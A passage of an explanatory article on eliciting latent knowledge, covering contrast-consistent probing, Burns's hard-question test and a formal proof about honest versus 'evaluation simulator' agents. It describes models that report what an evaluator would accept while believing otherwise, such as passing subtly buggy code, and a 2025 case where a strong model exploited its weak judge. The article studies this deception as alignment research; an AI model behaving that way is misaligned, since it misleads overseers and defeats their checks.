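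A third test conveyed Alice's opinion only through examples in the prompt. She sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct one.

They also found that telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally improved the methods' accuracy on TruthfulQA, and they argue that such an instruction shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. This objection is weaker than the others, because the instruction may have changed whether the model evaluated the answers at all, which would fit Burns's own worry that models may not think about truth.

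Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews. The unsupervised methods picked up whatever distinction was most prominent. One of the simpler methods looks for the direction in which the differences between x⁺ and x⁻ vary most. It doesn't use consistency, yet it scored 70.1% in Burns's original tests, about a point below CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also describes the problem in terms of prominence. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the final word, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

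### Burns's case that the candidates are few

Burns had raised a version of this problem in 2022. He proposed finding every feature, including "what a human would say" and the model's own belief, that satisfies the consistency conditions, and then identifying the right one. One could search for a first feature, then for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.

He expected the list to be short. A model might often need to consider whether a statement is true and whether people would think it true, but would seldom need to consider whether Bill Gates would think so, unless prompted to. He imagined that picking out the model's belief would take one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, seemed manageable to him.

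Very hard questions would then separate the model's belief from human opinion. Suppose a claim is about the melting point of a compound nobody has made, and the model can work it out. The feature for human opinion should give a probability of about 0.5, because people don't know the answer, while the feature for the model's belief might give 0.97. Researchers can see which feature's probability is further from 0.5 without knowing the right answer themselves.

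Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list of candidates is short. Representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs would be fairly consistent. Some evidence supports them. Joshi and colleagues' small arithmetic models computed the answers of truthful and untruthful speakers at the same time, and in Canavan and colleagues' datasets political side was more prominent than correctness. Sturgeon and colleagues' evidence points the other way, since having a model play Darwin hardly changed its truth signal for Darwin's mistaken beliefs. The number of candidates probably depends on the prompt and the data, so a list made with one set of questions might be incomplete for another.

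The test with hard questions has problems of its own.

- It eliminates only features that are unsure where people are unsure. The views of a conspiracy theorist, or of an imagined all-knowing expert, could be confident on the same questions. Burns discussed one such case, a feature for what a misaligned AI would say. He suggested that a simulated liar has to keep track of its lies, which might give it away, but he offered this only as a sketch.
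- It needs questions on which people know that they don't know. In the SmartVault, the person watching the video is confidently wrong, and a feature that predicts that person's opinion would be confident too. Researchers would have to identify the model's belief on other questions and rely on the feature keeping its meaning in the vault. Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, in which a truth signal reversed, show that this can fail.
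- It can't work on a model that knows no more than people do, because both features would then be unsure. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 had only one truth-like feature, roughly what a human would say is true.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem of the two reporters mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and add the agent's answer and reward as variables. The agent is the model in training, and it has its own version of this network, which may be wrong.

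For a question about a variable Y, the answer y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the agent's best guess, which means that for every other value ŷ,

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o),

where o is what the agent observes and P is the probability according to the agent's own version of the network. This definition ignores how sure the agent is. An agent that is 51% sure the diamond is safe counts as honest if it simply says so.

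Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but not truthful, because he lacked the information to do better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest but not truthful, because his picture of the world is wrong. If an agent has enough information to determine the answer and a sufficiently accurate picture of the world, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. A developer who could mark every answer correctly could therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers.

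Real developers can't do this for every question. In another example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct, and an engineer marks its verdicts. There are two cases.

If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the model can predict, such as always overlooking one kind of bug, then every model that earns the highest possible reward will be dishonest, because it gives the verdict the engineer would give even when it believes otherwise. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator, and the human simulator is one example. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the model can't predict them.

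If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other code, an evaluation simulator is still possible. The proof compares two goals:

U = 1 if the verdict is true, and 0 otherwise;
Ũ = 1 if the verdict matches the engineer's, and 0 otherwise.

Both goals give the same reward for every verdict on the training code, so an agent that pursues either one perfectly gets the maximum score. If the training method doesn't favor either of these agents, it may produce the one that pursues Ũ. When code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, that agent calls the code correct while believing it is faulty.

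Friedl and colleagues prove that such training can't guarantee an honest agent, but they don't prove that a dishonest one is likely, so the result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. The proof depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. If two agents have the same score and nothing else distinguishes them to the training method, it follows almost immediately that either could result.

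### Which assumptions a practical method could escape

Some of the theorem's assumptions make the problem easier than it really is. For example, it assumes that the agent and the developers share the same variables, which excludes the case where the best model of the world has no equivalent of "diamond". Dropping this assumption wouldn't help a developer, but dropping some of the others might.

The theorem covers training whose feedback depends only on the agent's answers, while a probe can also use the model's activations. But access to activations doesn't help by itself if people supply the probe's labels. A direction for truth and a direction for "the engineer would accept this" would fit those labels equally well, so we couldn't tell which one the probe had found.

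Developers could also settle for a high probability of honesty instead of a guarantee, or increase the number of cases the evaluator gets right. Each new kind of bug the engineer learns to recognise leaves fewer cases where an evaluation simulator would mislead anyone.

The most important assumption to reject is that training picks at random among all the rules that fit its data. In his reply to Burns, Christiano said training might favour the honest rule because that rule is simpler if truth lies along a single direction. In that case, he didn't see other truth-like features as a big problem, because he expected stricter consistency checks to rule out any that were nearly as simple.

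This argument is strongest when the reporter has to build its simulation of a person from scratch. A model trained on human text may already represent what people would say, because that is what it has to predict. Reading human opinion off the activations could then be as simple as reading off the truth, and a preference for simplicity would no longer favour honest reporters. Stricter consistency checks might still help, since people's opinions contradict one another more often than an accurate picture of the world would, but Farquhar and colleagues expect the beliefs of simulated people to pass them anyway. Whether such checks help probably depends on how closely the model represents people's inconsistencies, which the experiments on CCS didn't measure.

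Simplicity may also favour the direct translator less as models improve. The translator has to connect the model's concepts to human ones, which could take more steps as the model's concepts become less familiar. Simulating a person doesn't get harder in the same way, because people stay the same.

### Experiments that imitate the hard case

Researchers can't score a method on questions whose answers nobody knows, so they have to substitute questions they can answer, in settings where the model's output is wrong or the people supplying labels are unreliable.

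Mallen and Belrose created one stand-in by training models to make errors when the prompt contains the name "Bob". The models' output matches the truth on prompts without the name and differs from it on prompts with the name, much as the two reporters agree on some questions and differ on others. The probes followed the truth. But a competent person could have given the correct answers, so a probe for educated human opinion would have done just as well. The errors also came from deliberate fine-tuning, whereas a real model might learn human mistakes throughout pretraining.

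An experiment by Wen and colleagues in 2025 comes closer to testing a question beyond human ability. They trained a model on its own most coherent labels, and it was much better than people at telling which of two blog posts a man had written. The method therefore can't simply have recovered what those people would have said. However, people were mostly unsure about the posts, whereas in the vault example the camera makes them confidently wrong.

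In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI trained a strong model using a weaker model as the judge. The strong model's answers came to exploit the judge, as an evaluation simulator's would, but its confessions became more accurate. A flawed evaluator evidently doesn't corrupt every kind of report, at least when the conversation contains evidence the judge can check.

Li, Phuong and Tan's 2025 experiment with questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong suggests that a model can have something like a belief that differs from what people consider correct. But the experiment didn't test the case that matters most, in which the model is right and people are wrong.

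Among the 2026 experiments, Casademunt and colleagues tested censored Qwen3 models, which give false answers for a realistic reason, but people already know the censored facts. Canavan and colleagues used reliable labels from easier questions, which is how Christiano and colleagues' reporter learns, but the labels helped only sometimes.

None of these experiments combines people who are confidently wrong, a model with the correct information, and a later measurement to establish which was right. Researchers could build one from an example by Friedl and colleagues, in which a drone sends camera and laser scanner data to a person who can't interpret the scanner's readings. They could train a reporter on objects that the camera shows clearly, then ask it about objects that look closer or larger on camera than they are, and measure the objects afterwards. A direct translator would give the measured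 distance or size, while a human simulator would give the one a person would infer from the picture.
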